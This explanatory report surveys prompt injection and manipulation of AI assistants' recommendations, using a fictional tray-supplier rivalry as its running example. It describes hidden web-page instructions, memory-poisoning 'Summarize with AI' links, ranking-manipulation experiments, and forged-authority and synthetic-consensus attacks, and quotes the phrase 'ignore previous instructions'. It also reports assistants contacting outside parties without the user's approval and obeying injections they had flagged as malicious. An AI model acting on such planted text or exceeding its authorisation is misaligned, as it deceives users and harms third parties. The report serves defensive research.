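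$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_z |P(z)-Q(z)|$$

It equals 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If half of the cases are trusted and half untrusted, the best possible classifier looks at *Z* and guesses the origin that produces this value more often. It is wrong whenever the less likely origin was the true one, which gives a minimum error of

$$P_e^{*}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_z \min\{P(z),Q(z)\}=\frac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV}).$$

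Even when the separation is nearly complete, with a distance of 0.98, any classifier has an error rate of at least ½ × 0.02, or 1%.

This 1% is an average over the texts in the two distributions, not an attack success rate, and an attacker would choose wording from the region where the distributions overlap. However, the example concerns a single position, and a classifier that sees a whole passage has more evidence. Misjudging the origin of one token also does not necessarily change the answer. The 0.98 is illustrative, as Pant and colleagues did not measure this distance in a real model.

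### Does this make prompt injection unavoidable?

Pant and colleagues argue that no defence inside the model can guarantee perfect protection, because the model mixes trusted and untrusted text. Their standard concerns control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, use a tool or write to memory. These decisions may depend on what untrusted text means, but not on how it is encoded. If a model refuses a harmful request in plain English, it should also refuse it in base64, a code that turns text into an apparently random string of characters.

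The argument applies only if all text goes through the same embedding and attention, the design has no tamper-proof separation of text by origin, and control decisions come from this shared computation. It therefore does not cover models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, models whose attention can't carry untrusted text into a control decision, or systems in which ordinary software outside the model grants permissions. Operators can build such a permission check around an existing model.

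Pant and colleagues show that training and testing alone can't guarantee that a model will handle every wording of a message correctly. Developers can train and test it on only a finite number of wordings, while one message can take endlessly many forms, and good results on the tested wordings don't ensure good results on the others. They also draw the stronger conclusion that the model must fail on some untested wording, but this doesn't follow. A calculator tested on only a thousand sums could still be right on every sum.

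They also have to assume that trusted and untrusted text overlap deep inside the model. At the first step the overlap is certain, because instructions and data share many words. In later layers, each position also holds information from its surroundings, so the two kinds of text could in principle separate completely. To support the assumption, the researchers compared 300 samples from system prompts with 300 from user messages in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Of the five layers they checked, the difference was largest at layer 8 and then shrank. But their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, can't establish that two distributions overlap. The samples differed in content as well as role, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the role labels.

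When Pant and colleagues tested behaviour, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both small models, refused the harmful request under all five attacks. Some attacks changed the length or phrasing of the replies, which shows that the added text affected the computation, but neither model obeyed it. The researchers acknowledge that these changes don't violate their standard. Hidden orders also seldom worked in the study by Chen, Ren and colleagues, so a system may fail rarely even when nothing guarantees that it won't fail.

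The standard covers only part of the problem for named organisations. Recommending a tray supplier isn't one of the control decisions it covers. A model that obeyed an injected command in every encoding would also meet the standard, because it requires only consistency across encodings. Pant and colleagues describe the standard as a minimum requirement, and meeting it would not by itself make a model safe.

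### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, approached the question by experiment. Their test moves a short instruction, called a probe, between the part of the input that the model should obey and the part that it should only process. A model that separates the two should respond very differently. They define the separation score of a model *g* as

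$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\Big[D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)\Big]$$

where *s* is the task, *d* is the data and *x* is the probe. The first argument of *g* holds instructions and the second holds data. *D* measures the difference between the two distributions of answers, and 𝔼 denotes the average over many examples. A model that simply joins its two inputs together scores 0, because the probe has the same effect in both places.

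Researchers can't compute this score directly for real models, so Zverev and colleagues built a set of 9,160 examples with recognisable answers. In one, the model must classify a text about a product launch as positive, negative or neutral. The text ends with a question about what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text.

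The practical score covers only the probes that the model answers when they appear in the instructions. It is the share of those probes that the model does not answer when they appear in the data. If a model answers 80 of 100 probes in the instructions and still answers 60 of those 80 in the data, its score is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Zverev and colleagues also report utility, the share of probes in the instructions that the model answers, which is 80% in this example.

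| | Plain input | Best prompt | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, separation | 20.8% | 95.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-4, utility | 83.3% | 96.6% | Not tested |
| Seven open models, average separation | 37.5% | 52.6% | 95.5% |
| Seven open models, average utility | 67.8% | 62.3% | 50.0% |

For the second column, the researchers tried several ways of telling each model which part to obey and kept the one that worked best on separate examples. GPT-4 improved greatly, though its score may be inflated because the researchers also used GPT-4 to create much of the test material. Even at 95.3%, it answered roughly 400 probes that it should only have processed. The open models gained much less from prompting.

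Further training brought the open models to about the same score but made them worse at following legitimate instructions. Llama 2's utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. A model can score well on separation by following fewer instructions wherever they appear, so the two measures need to be read together. *ASIDE (2025)* later used the same examples to test a design that treats instruction tokens and data tokens differently inside the model.

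The plain-input scores exaggerate the problem somewhat. The models had no dedicated place for data, so the researchers put the task in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Developers train models to answer users, and a question about crows is a normal user question. The models tested are also several generations old. Larger or newer models in the same family often separated instructions from data less well than smaller or older ones, perhaps because they were better at doing two tasks at once. This may not hold for models with years of additional instruction-hierarchy training.

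### Style as a clue to the source

Recent models still confuse sources even when nobody is attacking them. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) asked 20 models to edit pasted text that had a casual comment from the user directly below it. The comment wasn't part of the text, but every model sometimes worked it into the edited version. For example, when DeepSeek V4 Pro revised a technical question, it turned the user's comment "I barely slept last night" into a remark about a sleepless night within the question.

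The rates ranged from 7.7% to 66.7%, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 19.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 29.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.0%. Adding a blank line before the comment didn't help, but putting markers around the pasted text reduced these three rates to 2.0%, 3.0% and 11.7%, respectively. Adding an instruction to leave out everything beyond the markers reduced all three to zero.

The models mistook the user's words for part of a document, which is the reverse of prompt injection, but the mistake shows how much a missing boundary matters. An injected sentence at the end of a forum snippet may have no marker separating it from the genuine posts before it. The models also made more mistakes when the user's comment resembled the pasted material, as when a code comment followed code. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate rose from 19.0% to 56.0%, although the comments also differed in meaning.

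Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the effect of style inside models. They placed the same passages of ordinary web text under five different role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal numbers. (These probes are unrelated to Zverev and colleagues' test instructions.) Because the wording was identical under every label, the classifier could learn only what the labels changed.

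They then applied the classifier to 200 real conversations. They measured text written in the style of a user's message, once with the correct user label and once with a tool label. If the label determined the internal role, the classifier should have switched from "user" to "tool". Across four models, it still gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88% under the tool label, and the probability of "tool" never exceeded 20%. In one model, changing the label lowered the average for "user" only from 99.7% to 87.6%.

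A small test on a conversation about gardening gave a similar result. With the correct labels, the classifier assigned the model's written reasoning to the reasoning role with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed all the labels, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as user text.

These readings help explain why a correct label can still not be enough. If a forum comment is phrased like a user's request, the model's internal numbers can resemble those for a real one. Ye and colleagues argue that models which resist injections do so mainly by recognising familiar attacks, not by tracking where text came from. If so, good results on known attacks may not carry over to unfamiliar wording. They measured models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may keep better track of labels. A classifier's reading alone doesn't prove how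 a model will act, but they found that the readings also predicted behaviour.

### False context without an instruction

Better tracking of labels would not help when the planted text contains no command. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. Whether the assistant should act depends on whether the claim of approval is true, which a filter that searches for instructions can't determine.

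Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. The relevant details are the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which the flow is permitted. A doctor may send a patient's results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to any action an assistant takes. An attacker can then succeed by giving false details that, if true, would make the action appropriate.

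To test existing filters, researchers created 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to act, for example under a company policy. In the other, it was a neutral remark, such as a note that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version used the typical language of a prompt injection.

The researchers tested whether two Meta classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could distinguish emails containing a false authorisation from neutral versions. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen email with a false authorisation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen neutral one. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

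This is a poor result, but the classifiers were designed to detect injected instructions, and the emails deliberately contained none. They also received only the email, so they could not check what the user had authorised. The experiment shows that a clean result from such a filter is very weak evidence that the claims in a document are true.

Assistants can also misjudge what a user has authorised when no one makes a false claim. In another test, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, with one the user had not, such as confirming a commitment to an outside supplier. GPT-5.2 contacted the outside party in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user explicitly required approval for external messages, GPT-5.2 still contacted the outside party in 12% of scenarios, while the other two never did. A clear instruction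 from the user gave strong protection in this test, but users don't always think to give one.

Strict separation can also block useful work. If the assistant disregards every approval that arrives by email, it will disregard genuine ones too. A purchasing manager might ask it to follow the ordering steps on Brackenholt's website, and a rule against obeying any retrieved text would prevent it from doing so.

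Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian express the conflict as a theorem about two situations that look identical to the assistant. In one, an action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has created the same appearance. Because the assistant has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability *p*. Its chances of making each mistake are therefore linked:

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{acts in the attack}}+\underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{blocks the appropriate action}}=1$$

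An assistant that acts 90% of the time will fall for 90% of the attacks and block 10% of the appropriate actions. If it acts only 10% of the time, the figures are reversed. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher.

The theorem holds only if the assistant can't tell the two situations apart. If it can call the department head or check a signed record, it has new information and may avoid both mistakes. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that checks will never cover every claim an attacker could make, but they don't prove that every system will face such a pair of situations. Their argument is plausible for assistants that work alone across many subjects, but much less certain for one with a narrow task and good records.

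The same difficulty arises when the assistant only answers questions. A comment that Brackenholt's trays failed a food-safety test looks the same whether a customer is reporting a real failure or Velmora's marketer invented it. Repeating a false claim would harm Brackenholt, while omitting a true one would deprive the bakery of a useful warning. An answer can take a middle course by attributing the claim to an anonymous comment and adding that the assistant found no confirmation. This helps the reader judge the claim, but Brackenholt may still lose the order.

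### Why perfect separation would leave false evidence

An assistant could avoid all influence from retrieved text only if its answer never depended on that text. For a question *x* and any two sets of retrieved passages *z* and *z′*, the probabilities of every answer *y* would have to be equal:

$$p(y\mid x,z)=p(y\mid x,z')$$

An assistant that ignored retrieved text would give a bakery the same advice whether its search returned a product recall or a soup recipe, so retrieval would serve no purpose.

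Separating instructions from data is a more modest goal. In the product launch example, an ideal model wouldn't answer the question about crows, but it would still read the rest of the text to judge whether it was positive or negative. If someone changed a complaint into praise, the model's verdict should change too. Likewise, a model with a perfect separation score could refuse every order in the marketer's comment and still count the invented leak as evidence against Brackenholt.

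Parameterised queries have the same limitation. They prevent a database from running a customer review as a command, but the database will still store a false review and return it word for word. To judge the claim about Brackenholt's trays, the assistant would need information that no role label contains, such as whether any laboratory has a record of the test.

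## Instructions hidden in web pages

Velmora's marketer can put an instruction to AI systems where café owners won't see it. A web server sends a page as code, which a browser uses to draw what a person sees. Much of the code never appears on the screen, but software that fetches the page for an AI model may still pass it to the model. A buyer who follows the assistant's link can read everything on the screen without finding the sentence that shaped the answer.

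Three papers from 2024 showed that text addressed to a model could move a product up in AI recommendations. Researchers have since found thousands of such instructions on the public web. Most are crude, and only about a tenth are meant to improve someone's reputation. Newer models seldom follow the ones that researchers have tested.

### Parts of a page that readers do not see

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) collected 15,387 instructions to AI systems from web pages and recorded which part of the page contained each one.

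| Carrier | Ordinary purpose | Instructions found |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | Technical details that a server sends ahead of the page | 7,887 |
| HTML elements | The page's own text and layout | 4,608 |
| Structured data | Facts about the page in a fixed format, mostly for search engines | 1,996 |
| Comments | Programmers' notes in the code | 675 |
| Metadata | Titles and descriptions, for example for link previews | 221 |

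Browsers do not display most of this text, but they do display text in HTML elements unless the page's styling hides it. The styling can match the text's colour to the background, shrink it to almost nothing or cover it. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded the pages in January 2026, they still found 2,939 of the 4,608 instructions in HTML elements, and 92% of those were invisible to a reader.

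A script can also write the instruction into the page after it loads. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, which the security company Palo Alto Networks published in March 2026, describes a scam advertisement that did this. A scanner that read only the original code could have missed the text.

The operator's software determines what reaches the model. A program that keeps only a page's text normally discards headers and comments, so more than half of the instructions in the table would never reach an assistant built this way. But the program also discards styling, so the model would receive white text on a white background as ordinary text.

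### The ranking experiments of 2024

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) added a carefully constructed string of text to a product's information page. For both products they tried, this made the model more likely to list the product first.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, worked with manufacturers' real pages in 50 product categories, from personal care to garden equipment. For each category they gave a model the pages of eight brands in random order and asked for a recommendation that covered all eight. They scored each product by its place in the answer. With *n* products, the one in place *i* scores

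$$s = n - i + 1,$$

so the first of eight scores 8 and the last scores 1.

Before testing any attacks, researchers rewrote each product's page to be about the other products in its category, so they could separate the effect of a product's name from the effect of its page. GPT-4 Turbo ranked products largely by name, and the content of the pages made little difference. However, it was easy to manipulate with an instruction, so a page about an obscure rival may still threaten a well-known brand.

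The researchers chose the lowest-ranked product in each category and put an instruction at the top of its page. A second model wrote the instruction, saw how the product then ranked, and revised its wording over several rounds. To compare models, Pfrommer and colleagues divided the average gain in score by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\tilde S]-\mathbb{E}[S]}{n-\mathbb{E}[S]}$$

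Here *S* is the product's score without the instruction and *S̃* is its score with the instruction. A product whose average score rises from 2 to 7, out of a possible 8, has gained 5 of the 6 available points, or 83%.

| Model | Average gain in places | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 57.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 82.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 95.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76.2% |
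| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo was easier to manipulate than its less capable predecessor. The Sonar test came closest to the conditions of a commercial search product. The researchers put altered copies of the pages on their own server, repeated the instruction 15 times in each, and gave Sonar the links. They reused the wording developed against GPT-4 Turbo, which still worked, but less well. Because Sonar received the links directly, the test does not show whether a search engine would have returned the pages.

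Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, attacked two products then in public use, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. Kumar and Lakkaraju had developed their method with access to the model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for commercial products. Nestaas and colleagues instead built 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news sites. They added instructions to some of the pages and could hide the text by making it tiny and white.

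In one test, Bing chose between an invented camera and real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without the hidden instruction and 59.4% with it. The rate for the real cameras was 57.9%.

A test with two invented cameras matters more for a company in Brackenholt's position. Without an attack, Bing always recommended both. With an instruction on one camera's page, it recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing couldn't recommend the first camera more than 100% of the time, so it must have recommended the second at most 40% of the time, although the second camera's page hadn't changed.

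The instruction can also be on a page that doesn't belong to the company that benefits. The researchers planted one on an unrelated page, telling the assistant to cite an invented newspaper and no other news source. On Bing this worked in at most 25% of attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for instructions on the promoted product's own page. It worked more often on Perplexity. In 80% of the successful attempts on Bing, the answer did not mention the page that carried the instruction. Brackenholt could check every link in such an answer without finding the cause, and the company that benefited could plausibly deny involvement.

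Most of these tests told the search engine to look on the researchers' own website, which a real buyer would not do. As a check, the researchers edited their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked highly for the laboratory's name, adding a hidden footnote that claimed the page was the only reliable source about their work. Perplexity and GPT-4o repeated the claim when asked an ordinary question about the laboratory. Bing and Perplexity often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, even though it was the top search result. This is stronger evidence than the camera tests, but the laboratory had no competitors trying to appear in the same answer.

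### Why competing companies might all do it

Nestaas and colleagues argue that companies in a market like this face a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off if they all do. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant recommends the two tray makers at these rates:

| | Brackenholt plants nothing | Brackenholt plants an instruction |
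|---|---|---|
| **Velmora plants nothing** | Velmora 60%, Brackenholt 60% | Velmora 20%, Brackenholt 90% |
| **Velmora plants an instruction** | Velmora 90%, Brackenholt 20% | Velmora 40%, Brackenholt 40% |

Planting an instruction takes Velmora from 60% to 90% if Brackenholt plants nothing, and from 20% to 40% if Brackenholt plants one too. If Brackenholt reasons the same way, both end up at 40%, although they could have had 60% if neither had planted anything.

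The researchers tested this by asking Bing and Perplexity to choose among four products while varying how many of the four pages carried an instruction. A product with a clean page gained by adding an instruction, no matter how many competitors had already done so. When all four pages carried instructions, every product appeared less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when several pages carried competing instructions.

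The experiment supports the argument for the assistants of early 2024, but the argument holds only under two conditions. First, planting an instruction has to make assistants recommend a company more, which is no longer true of all models. Second, the company must not expect a penalty that outweighs the gain. The experiment included no regulators, angry customers or search engines that remove offenders from their results.

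### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari and colleagues looked for prompt injections that people had actually planted in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed about half of its October 2025 release, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions", and searched every page and header for them.

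A match alone is weak evidence of an attack, since tutorials and news reports about prompt injection contain the same phrases. The researchers grouped similar matches and reviewed them by hand, but counted every match in a header as genuine because such phrases have no ordinary use there. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. They found the other confirmed cases by searching for the phrases in Censys and Shodan, two services that scan computers connected to the internet.

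The Common Crawl cases therefore give a better idea of how common the practice is. They appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. At that rate, most searches would not return an affected page, although Khodayari and colleagues call in-page prompt injection "widespread". Encounters through a search engine are probably rarer still, because rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular websites and highest among much less popular ones. But the instructions tend to persist. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an instruction then.

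Most people who hid instructions in web pages reused existing wording. When the researchers replaced details such as numbers with placeholders in the 15,387 instructions, they were left with 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of cases. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is an instruction for the model to return random numbers.

More than half of the instructions (8,894) are meant to disrupt whatever system reads them, usually by making it produce nonsense. Several thousand others come from publishers who want to protect their content or detect bots. The researchers classed 1,521 as reputation manipulation. Many of these have more than one purpose, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

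| Aim | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a product or other content | 1,040 | 1,006 | 35 |
| Force the model to cite a source | 542 | 541 | 2 |
| Force a positive review | 502 | 431 | 85 |
| Insert links to a website | 346 | 184 | 10 |
| Promote a job candidate | 48 | 40 | 23 |
| All reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |

The number of hosts is a better guide to how many organisations are involved than the number of instructions. Forced citation and forced praise have similar counts in the first column, but nearly all the forced citations seem to come from one website that repeats the same text on 540 pages, while forced praise is spread over 85 hosts. The study does not separately count instructions that disparage a competitor, so it can't show how often a company in Brackenholt's position is the target.

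In the Common Crawl data, 80.6% of the instructions were part of the website operator's own content. 17.6% were in material that platforms host for others, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and similar user posts. Explicit orders in a forum thread, like the one Velmora's marketer might write, appear to be rare.

The search could find only wording the researchers had thought to look for. By their own account it misses disguised text, languages other than English, images and new phrasings, and it would miss a website that shows the instruction only to AI agents. They report that 99% of the instructions were meant to replace the model's task outright, but that is largely because the search looked for phrases that do this. Nestaas and colleagues found in 2024 that greeting Bing by name and praising a product was sometimes enough. A keyword search for commands would probably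 miss such a page and would certainly miss false evidence.

### Reports from security companies

In April 2026, Google reported on its own search of Common Crawl. It used software to find known phrases and Gemini to assess whether each one fitted the surrounding page, and people then checked the results. Google found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away and instructions to promote one business over others. At least one of the promotional texts seemed to come from an automated search-optimisation tool. Some instructions were helpful, such as a request that AI summaries add relevant context. Unit 42's report opens with a visible request that AI agents treat its examples as educational and not follow them.

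Google repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found that cases in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The post gives no counts, so the rise could mean a few dozen extra pages or many thousands. The malicious category covers only data theft and destruction, and the post lists promotion separately. The rise therefore probably doesn't measure attempts to influence recommendations, although news coverage has grouped the two together.

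Unit 42 drew on data from Palo Alto Networks' security products. One of its 12 cases is a spa in Costa Rica whose website contained hidden instructions for AI systems to write a favourable review saying it was better than its competitors. Another is a fake site that posed as a well-known betting company and, in visible text at the foot of the page, called itself the only trusted source. The most elaborate was the scam advertisement, which contained 24 separate attempts to make an automated reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real review system.

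Visible text was the most common way of delivering instructions in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found few visible instructions. The two groups started from different collections of pages and counted different things, so the gap is weak evidence about the web as a whole. Still, a filter that looks only for hidden text would miss many instructions.

The security company Forcepoint published its findings in the same week as Google. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint also found planted payment instructions, which are dangerous mainly when an assistant can spend money.

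### Links that tell an assistant what to remember

Companies have also found a way to send instructions to an assistant without waiting for it to retrieve a page. Microsoft (2026) examined "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. If the assistant has a memory that lasts between conversations, it may store this instruction as the user's preference.

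Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in links that passed through email. The companies were real businesses in fields including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Free tools for making the buttons were available online.

Strictly speaking, this isn't indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in the user's message rather than in a document. That helps Velmora, because a model that ranks the user above retrieved pages will give the planted request the user's authority. The purchasing manager might click the button on Velmora's blog in March and ask about tray suppliers in May, when the retrieved pages may contain no trace of the instruction. Microsoft adds that an assistant that has learned to trust a website might also trust comments strangers leave there.

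Microsoft counted attempts, not how many of them changed a recommendation. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own Copilot. Users can usually delete what an assistant has stored through its settings, but Brackenholt cannot delete the preference because it is stored in other people's accounts.

### How newer models respond

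Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey the instructions the team had found. They picked 100 different instructions, each on its original page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the instruction instead of writing the summary.

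| Format of the page | Model obeyed | Model failed to answer properly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text followed the hidden instructions most often, 8.0% of the time. The other groups of models followed them 2.4% to 3.4% of the time in that format. The researchers think structure helps because it shows which sentences come from comments or hidden elements.

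Some of the rates are low partly because pages were too long for the model to process, which caused the failures in the last column. Leaving out the failed trials raises the figures for HTML and full responses only to about 1.4% and 0.3%, so length alone does not explain the difference. But small models failed most often and also followed the hidden instructions most often, so this correction may be too small. The plain-text figure could also be too low because stripping a page to its text normally removes headers and comments, so some of those trials may have contained no instruction.

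The two closed models in the test, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed the injected instruction in 5 of 800 trials and pointed it out in 201. In six trials across all the models, however, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

These rates are far below those of 2024, and they fit the result from Chen, Ren and colleagues, whose hidden orders also seldom worked. Since 2024, developers have trained models to give retrieved text lower priority than the user's request. However, the comparison makes the newer models look better than it should, because Pfrommer and colleagues refined each instruction until it worked, while most hidden instructions on the web are stock phrases that a developer could easily include in training. A low rate on stock phrases is weak evidence of how a model would handle a patient attacker. In the trials, models also wrote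 summaries rather than choosing between suppliers. Google's security team is cautious too. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

A model's resistance to an injected instruction can also hurt the company the instruction names. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added injection-like text promoting a brand to the documents that models retrieved. GPT models recommended the brand 23 percentage points more often. Claude models, mainly the Sonnet and Opus versions, recommended it less often than they did without the added text. They appeared to count the instruction against the brand rather than just ignore it.

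This changes the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. If planting an instruction lowers Velmora's rate from 60% to 40% while Brackenholt's page has none, Velmora has no reason to plant one. But a company can't choose which assistant its customers use, and a gain on one assistant may outweigh a loss on another.

The penalty also creates a risk, because the model can't identify who wrote the instruction. Velmora's marketer could post a clumsy order to recommend Brackenholt so that the assistant penalises Brackenholt. Nestaas and colleagues mention a similar trick in ordinary search, in which someone breaks the search engine's rules on a competitor's behalf so that the engine penalises the competitor. The context-ignorance training of Wallace and colleagues would prevent this if it worked perfectly, since the instruction would then neither help nor harm Brackenholt.

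## False evidence, and how models weigh conflicting sources

Velmora's marketer can influence an assistant without giving it instructions. Suppose the bakery's assistant retrieves three passages about Brackenholt's trays. Brackenholt calls them leakproof on its own page, a trade magazine found no leaks, and a forum commenter reports that a whole delivery leaked. The model has to produce one answer from these passages and anything it learned about Brackenholt in training.

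Experiments suggest that models give a lot of weight to passages that closely match the question and to claims that several sources repeat. Models are much worse at allowing for the possibility that those sources share an origin. But models differ widely, and one of the 13 that Chen and colleagues tested resisted every attack.

### When a passage contradicts the model's training

Even without any documents, a model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how these probabilities change when an outside source proposes an answer. They summarise the change as

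$$p(y\mid x,e)\;\propto\;q(y\mid x)^{w}\,\exp\phi_e(y)$$

Here *q* is the probability of answer *y* to question *x* before the model sees the evidence *e*, and *p* is the probability afterwards. *φₑ* is how strongly the evidence moves the model towards the answer it proposes, and is zero for every other answer. The exponent *w* (1 + *a* in their notation) is the weight given to the model's initial view. It equals 1 for a reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities.

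Suppose a model initially gives Brackenholt an 80% chance of being the better supplier and Velmora 20%, so Velmora's odds are 0.25. A planted review then triples those odds. If the model gives its initial odds full weight (*w* = 1), Velmora's odds rise to 0.75, a probability of 43%, and the model still recommends Brackenholt. If *w* = 0.4, the initial odds count as 0.25^0.4, or about 0.57, and the review raises them to 1.72, a probability of 63%, so the model recommends Velmora instead. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis found weights between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models they measured.

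A model's initial estimate still affects its answer because *w* is above zero. Models adopted a proposed answer more readily if they had already assigned it a higher probability, so a false report about a supplier is probably most dangerous when it fits something the model partly learned in training.

Models can also adopt an answer they can recognise as wrong. On logic problems, they correctly rejected certain answers when asked to check them, but adopted 93% to 100% of those answers when asked to solve the problem. Anyone can verify the answers to these problems, so the figures may not apply to tasks such as choosing a supplier. But they suggest that asking a model whether a claim is true may not reliably show whether the claim will affect its answers.

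### Relevance, reputation and repetition

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied passages that disagree with each other. They collected contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages on both sides. They then gave a model one paragraph arguing for yes and one arguing for no, and recorded which side its answer took. A paragraph's win rate is the share of such contests in which the answer agrees with it:

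$$\mathrm{WR}(p_{\text{yes}},q)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P_{\text{no}}}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[f(p_{\text{yes}},p,q)=\text{yes}\big]\Big]$$

where *f* is the model's answer to question *q* and *p* runs over the opposing paragraphs. The researchers tried every pair in both orders, so a paragraph that prevails in eight of ten contests against five opponents has a win rate of 80%.

A paragraph's similarity to the question predicted its win rate in every model except GPT-4. Adding an opening line that named the question raised a paragraph's win rate, while adding scientific references or a more objective tone made no difference or lowered it. Pages are also retrieved for their similarity to the question, so a marketer who imitates a buyer's wording may improve both a page's chance of being retrieved and its win rate.

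These were models from 2023 and earlier. The researchers gave them no web addresses or publication dates, so the models had little chance to favour a reputable source.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about a fictional person, building or company. They attributed each table to an invented source and asked the models to choose. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

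Repetition overturned this order. When the researchers showed a table from one social media user twice, against a single table from a government agency, all the models preferred the repeated version, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. When the researchers listed two different users above a single table, the shift was only about 6 points, so repeating the text mattered more than the number of people behind the claim. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also found that repetition, paraphrased duplicates and document order affect answers, though larger models tended to be more stable.

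### SearchGEO's 44 requests for recommendations

Chen and colleagues compared hidden orders and hidden claims on SearchGEO, a test system that also covers several kinds of visible false evidence. It contains 44 requests for advice, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each request, the researchers chose an invented product or service for the attacker to promote. After they corrected one scoring error, the models had recommended the invented option in none of the 572 runs that used only genuine search results.

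The researchers then replaced either the first search result or the first three with planted pages. Each model's first search always returned these pages, but later searches on other subjects went to the real web.

| Attack | What the planted material does | Results replaced | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Orders the model to recommend the product, in the page's code | 1 | 0.3% |
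| Hidden claim | Praises the product in the same parts of the code | 1 | 2.4% |
| Misleading snippet | Praises the product in the search extract but not on the page | 1 | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | Poses as an institution or expert | 1 | 14.2% |
| Synthetic consensus | Presents three apparently unrelated sources that agree | 3 | 24.8% |
| Authority with a citation chain | Adds a review that cites the authority and a forum post that cites both | 3 | 37.2% |

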